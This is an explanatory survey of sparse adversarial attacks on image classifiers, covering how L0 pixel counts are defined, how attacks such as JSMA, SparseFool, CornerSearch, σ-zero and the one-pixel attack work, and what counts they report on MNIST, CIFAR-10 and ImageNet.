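# How many pixels must change to flip an image classifier: counts on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

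## What is counted when pixels are counted

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to a class, such as the digit 7 or a frog, from a fixed list. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the image can make it assign the wrong class. Researchers call an image with such changes an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds the changes an attack. Many attacks change every pixel slightly. A sparse attack changes only a few pixels but may give them any value, so the result often looks like the original picture with some odd-coloured dots.

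### Scores, labels and the margin

The network computes a score, or logit, for each class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and keeps their order, so the label is the class with the highest score both before and after the softmax. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the label as $C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$, where $F(x)_i$ is the softmax output for class $i$.

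Whether an attack has worked depends on the gap between two scores. Let $f_j(x)$ be the score of class $j$ for image $x$, and $y$ the correct class. The margin is

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

Suppose a network gives a handwritten 3 a score of 9.1 for "3", 6.4 for "8" and less for every other digit. The margin is 9.1 − 6.4 = 2.7. If a change to the image lowers the score for "3" by 1.5 and raises the score for "8" by 1.5, the margin drops to −0.3 and the label flips. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on sparse attacks, counts an attack as successful when the margin is below zero. The margin also shows how close a failed attempt came, which the label alone does not, so it is a natural quantity for an attack to reduce.

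### Three datasets

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *$\sigma$-zero*, name MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as the three most popular datasets for testing classifiers against attacks.

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, according to *THE MNIST DATABASE* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges. The digits were originally black and white. According to Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*, MNIST's creators shrank each digit to fit a 20×20-pixel box, which introduced grey levels, and centred it in a 28×28 image. At least 384 of the 784 pixels are therefore empty background, and an attack may change those too.

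CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. It has 60,000 images, of which 10,000 are for testing, with 1,000 test images from each class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually resize them to 224×224 pixels before feeding them to a network.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Pixels | Channel values |
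|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 28×28, grey | 784 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32×32, colour | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet (usual size) | 1,000 | 224×224, colour | 50,176 | 150,528 |

The number of pixels in an ImageNet input depends on the network's input size, not the size of the original photograph. The Inception v3 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 299×299 images, or 89,401 pixels, so 50 changed pixels are a smaller share of its input than of a 224×224 image.

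A flipped label counts as an error only if the picture still shows what it showed before. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which nearly all of the 349 participants still recognised an image when fewer than 5.61% of its pixels had changed. That is 44 pixels on MNIST and 57 on CIFAR-10.

### The L0 distance and the problem to solve

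The L0 distance between two inputs is the number of entries in which they differ, regardless of how large each difference is. Carlini and Wagner discuss it alongside two other common measures, the L2 distance (Euclidean distance) and the L∞ distance (the largest change to any single entry). In an MNIST digit with grey levels scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of 0.28, but an L0 distance of 784. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on all three measures.

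Finding the fewest changes that flip a label is then an optimisation problem. Write $x$ for the image as a list of $d$ values between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ for the changes, a list of the same length that is zero wherever the image stays as it was. In the form that Cinà and colleagues use, with $f$ here standing for the label that the network assigns, the task is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

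The last condition is the box constraint, which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Without it, an attack could overwhelm the network by making one pixel a thousand times brighter than white.

Image files store only whole numbers from 0 to 255, which further restricts the changes an attack can make. Carlini and Wagner search over continuous values, round the result, and run a short extra search if the rounded image no longer fools the classifier. Some attacks don't need rounding. The random search in *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022), for example, sets every value it changes to 0 or 1, which the file stores as 0 or 255.

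### One colour pixel, up to three changes

A pixel in a grey image has one value, so there is only one way to count changes. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and papers differ on whether to count changed pixels or changed values.

Take a pixel with red 0.2, green 0.5 and blue 0.9. Setting red to 1 and leaving the rest alone changes one pixel and one channel value. Setting the pixel to pure red (1, 0, 0) still changes one pixel, but three channel values. The pixel count is the number of positions at which anything changed, and the channel count is the number of single values that changed. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, write the pixel count for colour images as

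$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \max_{j=1,2,3} \mathbb{1}\left[\,|y_{ij}-x_{ij}| \neq 0\,\right],$$

where $d$ is now the number of pixels, $y$ the altered image, $i$ runs over pixels and $j$ over the three channels. The maximum is 1 as soon as any channel of the pixel has changed. Replacing it with a sum gives the channel count.

If the smallest successful change to an image touches $p$ pixels, the smallest number of channel values that must change is between $p$ and $3p$, because each pixel has at most three channel values and $c$ changed channel values lie in at most $c$ pixels. The number can fall anywhere in that range, and the best changes under one count need not be the best under the other. For example, an attack limited to three channel values can slightly change the red value of three distant pixels, while an attack limited to one pixel must make all its changes there.

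Croce and colleagues therefore treat a budget of pixels and a budget of channel values as different threat models (statements of what an attacker may do) and call them "not directly comparable". Their results support this distinction. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks under the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all changes. The network was wrong on 81.0% of the test images when the attack could change 24 pixels, but on only 38.3% when it could change 24 channel values.

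Some papers count pixels and others count colour channels, but both write the count as $\|\delta\|_0$. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and do not consider it meaningful to let an attacker change one colour plane but not another. They note that JSMA, an earlier attack, counts every channel separately. Cinà and colleagues give CIFAR-10 images 3,072 modifiable inputs, so they count channels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers separate modes for single values, whole pixels and groups. A count of 10 may therefore describe quite different amounts of change in different papers.

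### Kinds of attack, and what each one reports

A minimum-size attack looks for the smallest successful change to each image and returns one number per image. A fixed-budget attack tries to flip the label by changing at most $k$ pixels, the budget, and returns only success or failure for each image. Sparse-RS, for instance, always uses its whole budget, on the reasoning that larger changes should succeed sooner. A success at $k = 50$ therefore doesn't show that the image needed 50 changed pixels; three might have been enough.

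Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how each score responds to a small change in each input value. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the output, which is all the scores in a score-based attack and only the label in a decision-based attack. This distinction matters a great deal for judging a real threat but less for pixel counts, because an altered image that flips the label is equally good evidence however the attacker found it.

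The count also depends on whether the attack is targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen beforehand. The smallest untargeted change is the smallest over all wrong targets, so a targeted count can never be lower than the true untargeted minimum for the same image. Carlini and Wagner run only targeted attacks and report three figures: the easiest wrong class (best case), a random one (average case) and the hardest (worst case). Only the best case is comparable with an untargeted count, and on ImageNet the comparison is approximate because they try only 100 random targets out of the 1,000 classes to save time.

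Papers report the results as a few summary numbers. Suppose an attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible is run on five correctly classified images. It flips four of them by changing 3, 7, 8 and 15 pixels, and fails on the fifth.

- The median size is 8. Cinà and colleagues enter a failure as infinity (and an image that the network already misclassified as 0), so the median itself becomes infinite once an attack fails on more than half of the images. A mean has to leave the failures out, and can look better for it: here it is 8.25 over the four successes.
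- The attack success rate at $k = 10$ is 60%, since three of the five changes fit within ten pixels. At $k = 20$ it is 80%. One run of a minimum-size attack yields the whole curve of success against $k$, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each point on it.
- The robust accuracy at $k = 10$ is 40%. This is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and that also survive the attack. Croce and colleagues report its complement, the robust error.

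The median size is the number of pixel changes needed to flip the middle image, so it doesn't show how many the hardest images needed. If the success rate is 95% at 50 pixels, most of the flipped images might have needed only two changes.

### Why nearly every count is an upper bound

An attack can search single-pixel changes almost exhaustively. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch begins by setting each pixel in turn to each of eight extreme colours, skipping the colours in between. On CIFAR-10, this takes 8,192 trial images. For five pixels, there are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose the positions alone.

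A problem can be easy even when it involves a large number of combinations. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, consider inputs that are either 0 or 1 and ask whether changing at most $k$ of them can alter a model's output. For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, this can be answered with little more than sorting. Suppose the total is above the threshold. Flipping input $i$ lowers the total by $w_i$ if the input is 1 and by $-w_i$ if it is 0, whatever the other inputs are. The best $k$ flips are therefore the $k$ that lower the total most, and if they don't change the output, no other $k$ will.

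In a neural network, the effect of one change depends on the others, so sorting no longer works. Barceló and colleagues prove that the same question is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Their proof is a reduction from vertex cover, the known hard problem of deciding whether one can pick at most $k$ nodes of a graph so that every edge has at least one picked end. The reduction uses a network with one input per node that outputs 1 exactly when every edge has an end switched on. If all inputs start off, flipping the output with at most $k$ changes is the same task as finding a cover of at most $k$ nodes. A method that solved the pixel problem in polynomial time for every network would also solve vertex cover, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time, so no such method exists unless P = NP.

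This result concerns the worst case, and a particular trained network could be easier, but in practice large networks have not been easy enough for an exact solution. *SparseFool* (2018), which introduced one of the faster sparse attacks, states that no method can guarantee finding the global minimum in general. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that for some networks the problem can be written exactly as a mixed-integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem, but that solving it takes too much computation for large, normally trained networks.

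Researchers instead use heuristics, which can stop before finding the smallest set of pixels. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with all pixels free to change and repeatedly freezes the ones that matter least, until it can freeze no more. They describe the remaining set as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", since a quite different, smaller set may also flip the label.

A successful attack therefore shows only that the true minimum for that image is no larger than the number of pixels changed. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained $\ell_0$-sparse optimization problems* (2025) shows how loose this bound can be. It applies three solvers to the same MNIST network and the same 100 images, and they change about 11, 17 and 29 pixels on average. The published figure would have been 29 if only the third solver had existed, and the experiment does not rule out a fourth solver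 that needs only six.

An attack can fail on an image that could be flipped within its pixel budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports two attacks, each with a budget of 20 pixels, on a CIFAR-10 network whose training included sparse attacks. The network's robust accuracy was 84.0% under one attack and 58.0% under the other. At least 26% of the test images therefore survived the first attack even though changing 20 pixels was enough to flip them.

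These errors all make the network look more robust than it is. For the images tested, a published median size or robust accuracy can be too high but not too low, and a success rate at $k$ can only understate the share of images that $k$ changes would flip. Bounds in the other direction require a certificate, a proof that no change of up to $k$ pixels flips the label of a given image.

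## Searches for the smallest change to each image

A minimum-size attack has to find which pixels to change in each image and what values to give them. Gradients help with the values because they show whether brightening or darkening a pixel lowers the margin. They are less useful for choosing the pixels, because a pixel is either changed or unchanged, with no gradient between the two. Published attacks differ mainly in how they choose the pixels.

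### Growing a set of pixels, or shrinking one

The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), introduced by Papernot and colleagues in 2016, is one of the earliest sparse attacks. It is a targeted attack that selects its changes greedily. At each step, it computes how each input value affects every class score, then ranks the values by how much changing them would raise the target class's score and lower the others. It pushes the top-ranked values to their limit and repeats until the network outputs the target label.

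The usual version of JSMA ranks pairs of values, because changing two values together can move the image towards the target class when changing either alone does not. An MNIST image has about 307,000 such pairs, but a 224×224 colour image has about 11 billion pairs of channel values. *SparseFool* leaves JSMA out of its ImageNet tests because ranking pairs takes so much computation. Ranking single values takes much less computation but can stall. *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (Césaire, Schott and colleagues, 2020) shows an ImageNet image on which a single-value version still fails after more than 3,000 steps.

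JSMA also never undoes a change, so a pixel changed at the first step stays in the count even if later changes make it unnecessary.

The L0 attack that Carlini and Wagner published in the same year instead shrinks the set of pixels it may change. Each round runs their L2 attack on the pixels still in the set, then removes the pixel whose change contributes least to the error. The attack estimates this contribution by multiplying each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel. When the L2 attack can no longer succeed, the L0 attack returns the last successful image. Carlini and Wagner report success on every image, even against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They also describe their L0 attack as the first published attack to cause targeted errors on ImageNet.

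The Pointwise attack, by Schott and colleagues, shrinks the set of altered pixels without gradients, using only the predicted label. It scatters black and white dots over the image until the label flips, then restores each altered pixel to its original value if the label stays wrong. It stops when restoring any single remaining pixel would correct the label. The remaining set isn't necessarily the smallest, and it depends on where the first dots fell. Running the attack several times from different dots reduces this problem.

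SparseEvo, a later label-only attack by Vo and colleagues (2022), replaces the one-by-one restoration with an evolutionary search. It takes a second image that the network labels differently and treats each pixel as a choice between the two images. It recombines and mutates these choices, keeping the combinations that preserve the wrong label while taking more and more pixels from the original.

### Treating the decision boundary as flat

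The decision boundary is the surface on which the correct class and another class have equal scores, so that the margin is zero. *SparseFool* relies on earlier findings that this surface curves very little near a typical image. If it were perfectly flat, the network would behave like a linear classifier nearby, and choosing pixels would be easy. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. It runs DeepFool, an earlier attack that changes all pixels slightly, to find a point just across the boundary.
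2. At that point it computes the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. This gives a list of weights $w$, one for each input value, which describes the flat approximation of the boundary.
3. It changes the input value with the largest weight by exactly the amount needed to reach the flat boundary. If the value hits 0 or 1 first, the attack leaves it there and moves on to the next-largest weight.
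4. If the network's label still hasn't changed, because the real boundary curves away, the attack repeats all this from the altered image.

The setting $\lambda$ puts the attack's target somewhat beyond the estimated boundary. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the number of rounds and failures but increases the number of changed pixels.

Step 3 enforces the box constraint, which keeps pixel values within the valid range. The paper also tested a simpler version without this constraint. It flipped almost every ImageNet label on a VGG-16 network while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but it relied on colour values that no image file can store. When those values were clipped to the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%.

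SparseFool is fast, but it minimises the L1 distance (the sum of the changes) as a stand-in for L0 (the number of pixels changed), so it can change more pixels than necessary. Suppose that reaching the boundary takes a total effect of 2.5. Pixel A has weight 5 but is already at 0.9, so it can rise by only 0.1. Pixel B has weight 3 and is at 0. SparseFool first raises A by 0.1, which contributes 0.5, and then raises B by 0.67, which contributes the other 2. Raising B alone by 0.83 would also reach the boundary. SparseFool's solution has the smaller sum of changes (0.77 against 0.83), but it changes two pixels instead of one.

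On standard networks, the median share of pixels that SparseFool changed was:

- 1.66% on MNIST, or 13 pixels, for a LeNet network
- 1.07% and 1.27% on CIFAR-10, or 11 and 13 pixels, for VGG-19 and ResNet-18
- 0.14% on ImageNet for Inception-v3, 0.18% for VGG-16, 0.23% for ResNet-101 and 0.29% for DenseNet-161.

The attack flipped 99.93% of the MNIST labels and all of the others. A flip is any change in the network's own label, even if the original label was wrong. The choice of pixels mattered, since changing the same number of randomly chosen channel values to black or full brightness flipped only 9.6% to 18.2% of the ImageNet labels. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained against L∞ attacks, the median rose to 2.44%, almost double the figure for the standard ResNet-18, though the paper calls this a slight change.

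These medians are loose upper bounds on the smallest change, at least on CIFAR-10. The same paper also reports results for the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search, with a pixel budget that started at one and grew until the label flipped. On 100 images, its median was 0.15% of the pixels for VGG-19 and 0.2% for ResNet-18, or about two pixels. SparseFool needed six or seven times as many. On MNIST, the one-pixel attack needed more pixels than SparseFool, changing 9.43% of them.

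VFGA, Césaire and colleagues' attack, avoids the mistake in the example with pixels A and B. It multiplies each gradient by how far the value can still move, so it would score A at 0.5 and B at 3 and start with B. It then tries ten random increases to the value that scores best for an increase, and ten random decreases to the value that scores best for a decrease. It keeps the change that helps most and continues with the remaining values until the label flips.

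Césaire and colleagues tested VFGA on standard networks, using only images that the networks classified correctly, and it flipped all of them. Their counts are of changed channel values, which they call pixels. The medians were 11 (ResNet-18) and 7 (VGG-19) on CIFAR-10, and 64 (Inception-v3) and 43 (VGG-16) on ImageNet. The means were higher, especially for Inception-v3 (198), because a minority of images took far more changes than the rest. The most resistant CIFAR-10 image took 285 changes on ResNet-18. An older attack by Brendel and colleagues achieved lower medians on all four networks (8, 6, 37 and 25, in the same order), but used roughly twenty times as much computation on CIFAR-10. VFGA's counts are therefore well above the true minimum for many images.

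### Testing every single pixel first

CornerSearch, by Croce and Hein, needs the network's scores but no gradients. It first tries changing one pixel at a time, and stops if any of these changes flips the label. On MNIST, it sets pixels only to black or white in these trials.

Otherwise the attack ranks the one-pixel changes by how far each moved the scores. It makes one ranking for each wrong class and one for wrong classes in general. It then looks for two changes that work together, then three, and so on up to a limit. Each trial draws its changes at random from the top $N$ of a ranking, and the probability of drawing the change in place $i$ is

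$$P(Z=i) = \frac{2N-2i+1}{N^2}.$$

With $N = 100$, the top change has a probability of 1.99% and the last 0.01%, and three quarters of the draws come from the top fifty. The attack makes 1,000 trials per ranking at each size, or 10,000 for ten classes. There are about 75 million ways to choose five changes from a hundred, so the search covers only a small part of the combinations. It relies on the assumption that changes which do well alone will usually also do well together.

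Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with older attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained a separate Network in Network classifier without any defence. They ran Pointwise with ten restarts per image. The counts are in pixels, and the success rates are shares of the images classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Access | MNIST success | MNIST median | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median |
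|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Gradients | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | Gradients | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| SparseFool | Gradients | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Pointwise | Label only | 92.35% | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| CornerSearch | All scores | 97.38% | 7 | 99.56% | 2 |

The two attacks that don't use gradients found the smallest changes. One of them, Pointwise, used only the classifier's predicted label, which suggests that the gradient-based attacks of the time made poor use of their extra information. Some of the gap may come from implementation, because Croce and Hein ran JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack from a public software library but reimplemented SparseFool.

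CornerSearch's median of 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 is at most one above the true median for these images, because a label flip needs at least one changed pixel. The median of 7 on MNIST could be as much as six too high. Ten repeated runs gave the same medians, so they don't depend on chance. However, all ten runs used only extreme colours, combinations from the top 100, and no more than 50 pixels.

For larger images, Croce and Hein used Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad groups. Unlike in ordinary ImageNet, mistaking one class for another in the same group doesn't count as an error. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 89 correctly classified images of 50,176 pixels each, with a limit of 1,000 changed pixels. CornerSearch flipped 83 of them (93.26%), with a median of 50 changed pixels and a mean of 106.7. SparseFool flipped all 89, with a median of 101 pixels.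 CornerSearch took about 16 minutes per image and SparseFool 17 seconds.

### Replacing the count with a smooth function

The attack σ-zero, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, uses gradients to choose the pixels as well as their values. To do so, it replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001 .$$

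An unchanged value contributes 0 to the sum, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, and a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996. A smaller $\sigma$ brings the function closer to the true count but makes it steeper near zero.

The attack then tries to minimise

$$\max\big(m(x+\delta),\,0\big) + \mathbb{1}[\text{label still correct}] + \frac{1}{d}\,\hat{\ell}_0(\delta),$$

where $m$ is the margin. The first term is positive while the label is still correct and zero once it has flipped. The second term adds 1 while the label is correct. The third term always stays below 1, so any altered image that fools the network has a lower total than any that doesn't. While the label is correct, the gradient mostly works to lower the margin. Once the label has flipped, only the third term has a gradient, and the search turns to reducing the number of changes. Carlini and Wagner's formula contains a constant that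 balances these two aims, which they have to tune for each image. The σ-zero formula has no such constant.

The smooth count tends to leave many changes that are close to zero but not exactly zero, and each of them still counts as a change. After every step, σ-zero therefore resets all changes smaller than a threshold $\tau$ to zero. It raises the threshold if the image still fools the network, so that the next step removes more changes, and lowers it otherwise, so that more changes remain.

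In an invented example, an image has four values and a margin of 0.5. The threshold starts at 0.3 and the step size $\eta$ at 1, as in the published settings. For simplicity, the gradient of the margin is assumed to be the same everywhere. No values have changed at the start, so the smooth count has a gradient of zero and the direction of the first step depends only on the margin.

| Stage | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
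|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gradient of the margin | −2.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient divided by its largest entry | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Change after a step against the gradient | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Change after enforcing the range 0 to 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Change after applying the threshold 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the largest entry (2.0, ignoring the sign) makes the size of the step independent of how steep the network's scores are. The first value can rise by only 0.7 before reaching the maximum of 1, so its change shrinks from 1.0 to 0.7. The threshold removes the two smallest changes. The new margin is 0.5 − 2 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.5 = −1.4, so two changes have flipped the label. The attack stores this result and raises the threshold by 0.01 times the step size, to about 0.31.

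Now suppose the search is at the same point much later, when the step size is down to 0.1 and the threshold is up to 0.42. The label has flipped, so only the smooth count has a gradient. That gradient is about 2.7 times as large for the change of −0.5 as for the change of 0.7, because the function is steeper for smaller changes. After the step, the changes are 0.66 and −0.4. The second is smaller in size than the threshold, so it is set to zero. The margin is 0.5 − 2 × 0.66 = −0.82, so the label is still wrong with only one change.

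If the attack removes too much, the label returns to the correct class and the margin's gradient acts on all the values again, including those that had dropped out. JSMA and VFGA can't revise their choices this way. The published runs repeat the update 1,000 times per image, with steadily smaller steps, and return the smallest change that worked.

Cinà and colleagues also ran the attack without some of its parts. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the full version changed a median of 32 channel values. The median rose to 65 without gradient normalisation and to 3,070 out of 3,072 without the threshold, even though the smooth count was still part of the objective. Keeping the threshold fixed instead of letting it rise and fall did not change the median on this network, so most of the benefit comes from having a threshold at all.

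### The counts that σ-zero reached

Cinà and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 images from ImageNet. The counts are numbers of changed channel values. The last column gives the share of images misclassified after at most 24 changes, including those misclassified from the start.

| Dataset | Network | Median | Wrong within 24 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
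| MNIST | Adversarially trained (CNN-DDN) | 16 | 83.8% |
| MNIST | Adversarially trained (CNN-Trades) | 9 | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 5 | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained, L∞ | 11 | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained, L2 | 15 | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained to resist L1 attacks (first network) | 20 | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained to resist L1 attacks (second network) | 32 | 38.6% |
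| ImageNet | Standard ResNet-18 | 5 | 82.6% |
| ImageNet | Robust to L∞, 62.6% accurate | 3 | 76.9% |
| ImageNet | Robust to L∞, 76.9% accurate | 13 | 66.7% |
| ImageNet | Robust to L∞, 72.3% accurate | 23 | 50.7% |

Five further robust CIFAR-10 networks had medians between 10 and 13. The standard WideResNet, whose median of 5 comes from the paper's appendix, is the only CIFAR-10 network in the paper without a defence. The two networks trained to resist L1 attacks needed the most pixel changes among these networks. This is plausible because L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes on few values, which makes them more similar to sparse attacks than L2 or L∞ attacks are. Both MNIST networks, with medians of 16 and 9, had undergone adversarial training, whereas CornerSearch's 7 pixels were for an undefended network.

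The robust ImageNet network's median of 3 is lower than a standard network's because images misclassified before the attack count as 0. The robust network is only 62.6% accurate, so if the 1,000 images are typical, about 37% of them counted as 0. In that case, at most about a fifth of the correctly classified images flipped with one or two changes. The median over correctly classified images alone would almost certainly be higher than 3, though not above 24. Two other robust ImageNet networks have a median of 0. The effect is small on the standard CIFAR-10 network, which is 94.8% accurate.

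The medians also depend on how long the search runs. Cutting the search from 1,000 updates per image to 100 raised the median from 5 to 9 on the standard CIFAR-10 network and from 5 to 10 on the standard ImageNet network. Even 1,000 updates are sometimes too few. When Cinà and colleagues limited σ-zero to 24 changes on the first MNIST network, it succeeded on 83.7% of the images after 1,000 updates and on 88.6% after 5,000, so the shorter search missed a small enough change on at least 4.9% of the images.

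*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, from October 2025, also uses a smooth count. In the whole-pixel mode of its attack, ATOS, a pixel with changes $\delta_1, \delta_2, \delta_3$ contributes

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\delta_3^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

ATOS begins with a large $\sigma$, which makes the function easy to minimise, then halves $\sigma$ in stages so that the function approaches the true count. At the end it rounds values to the whole numbers an image file can store, which turns the smallest changes into zeros. If the result doesn't fool the network, the attack gives more weight to the classification error and starts again.

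On a small CIFAR-10 network with 79.5% accuracy, the pixel version of ATOS changed 6 pixels (18 channel values). The version that treats every channel value separately changed 14 channel values, spread over 10 pixels. On ImageNet, the pixel version changed 98 pixels for a ResNet-152 and 211 for a vision transformer, ViT-S/16. It flipped every image in the test, which included only images that the networks had classified correctly. It is unclear from the paper whether these figures are means or medians.

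The minimum is well below 211 pixels, because an earlier method in the same test, the Gradual Sparse Attack, changed only 142 on the vision transformer, with a success rate of 99.9%. ATOS's ImageNet counts are also far higher than σ-zero's median of 5 channel values on ResNet-18. But the networks are different and the ATOS paper doesn't include σ-zero in its comparison, so the gap is weak evidence of which attack is better.

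On MNIST, the best solver in *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (September 2025) changed about 11 pixels on average. CornerSearch had a lower mean of 9.21 pixels six years earlier, but on a different network and counting only the 97.38% of images it managed to flip.

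## How many images fall when only k pixels may change

Fixed-budget attacks give a lower bound on the share of images that $k$ pixels can flip. The smallest published budget is a single pixel.

### One pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, search for a pixel's position and new colour together, using only the class probabilities that the network returns. Their search method, differential evolution, keeps a population of candidates and combines them to make new ones. Each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values.

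The attack starts with 400 candidates at random positions and with random colours. In each generation it makes 400 children, each from three randomly picked candidates:

$$x_{\text{child}} = x_{r_1} + 0.5\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3}).$$

If the three candidates are (10, 12, 200, 40, 90), (20, 8, 250, 100, 10) and (16, 14, 150, 60, 50), the child is (12, 9, 250, 60, 70), a strong red pixel at column 12, row 9. Each child is compared with only one parent and replaces it if the child brings the network closer to the wrong answer. This keeps a few good candidates from taking over the population early. Over a run of up to 100 generations, the attack tries about 40,000 of the 17 billion possible one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image.

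Su and colleagues ran the attack on two versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, with very different results.

| Test set and goal | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, any wrong class | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original, one chosen class | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |
| Kaggle, any wrong class | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle, one chosen class | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |

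The Kaggle version comes from a competition website and has 300,000 images. Su and colleagues found that many were rotated, clipped or blurred, or contained random bad pixels. They attacked 500 of these images per network without removing the misclassified ones, and seem to have taken the network's own prediction as the correct label. On the original test set, they attacked only images that the networks classified correctly. They also retrained the three networks with small modifications.

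The misclassified images can't explain the whole gap. The all-convolutional network was 85.6% accurate. If it was equally accurate on the Kaggle images, and if every misclassified image flipped, about 63% of the correctly classified ones must have flipped too. That is almost three times the 22.6% on the original test set. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks are more accurate and more confident on the cleaner images, which makes the attack harder. The original test set is therefore the better guide for ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. On that set, changing one pixel is enough to flip at least a fifth to a third of the correctly classified images, depending on the network.

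A cruder search, which changed random pixels to random colours, also did well on the Kaggle images. It flipped 49.70% of the labels on the all-convolutional network and 41.72% on Network in Network, but only 15.57% on VGG-16. The paper gives both 100 and 80,000 as the number of tries per image, so it is unclear how many random changes this took.

### The two ImageNet figures for one pixel

Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on ImageNet images of 227×227 pixels. The final version of their paper gives a success rate of 16.04% on 105 images, while the February 2018 version gives 41.22% on 600 validation images.

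The final version doesn't explain the drop, but the older figure probably consists mostly of images that AlexNet misclassified before the attack. AlexNet's accuracy was 57.26%, so it got about 42.7% of the images wrong without any attack. The older version doesn't mention removing these images. If it counted them as successes, an attack that changed nothing would have scored about 42.7%, give or take two points of sampling error. The final version can hardly have counted them, or its rate would also have been above 40%.

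The final version also uses a different sample, converts the images to a lossless format and resizes them with a nearest-neighbour filter. Su and colleagues note that such preparation can affect the success rate.

The newer figure is imprecise because 16.04% of 105 images is only about 17 images. Sampling error alone could move it by seven percentage points either way. It also probably understates what one pixel can do to AlexNet, because the attack made no more trials than on CIFAR-10 despite having 50 times as many positions to search.

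### Three and five pixels

On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues flipped 86.53% of the labels with three pixels on the all-convolutional network, and 86.34% with five pixels on Network in Network. Because the networks differ, the two figures don't show how much the extra pixels raise the success rate.

An independent reimplementation, *one pixel attack keras*, tested all three budgets on each of seven CIFAR-10 networks. It used 100 images per experiment, a population of 400 and at most 75 generations.

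| Network | Test accuracy | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 74.9% | 63% | 92% | 93% |
| Plain convolutional network | 88.8% | 13% | 58% | 63% |
| Network in Network | 90.8% | 34% | 73% | 73% |
| ResNet | 92.3% | 34% | 79% | 79% |
| DenseNet | 94.7% | 31% | 71% | 69% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.3% | 19% | 58% | 65% |
| CapsNet | 79.8% | 19% | 39% | 36% |

The 34% for Network in Network is close to the 35.2% that Su and colleagues found on the original test set. Changing three pixels instead of one roughly doubles or more than doubles the success rate on every network except LeNet, where the one-pixel rate was already high.

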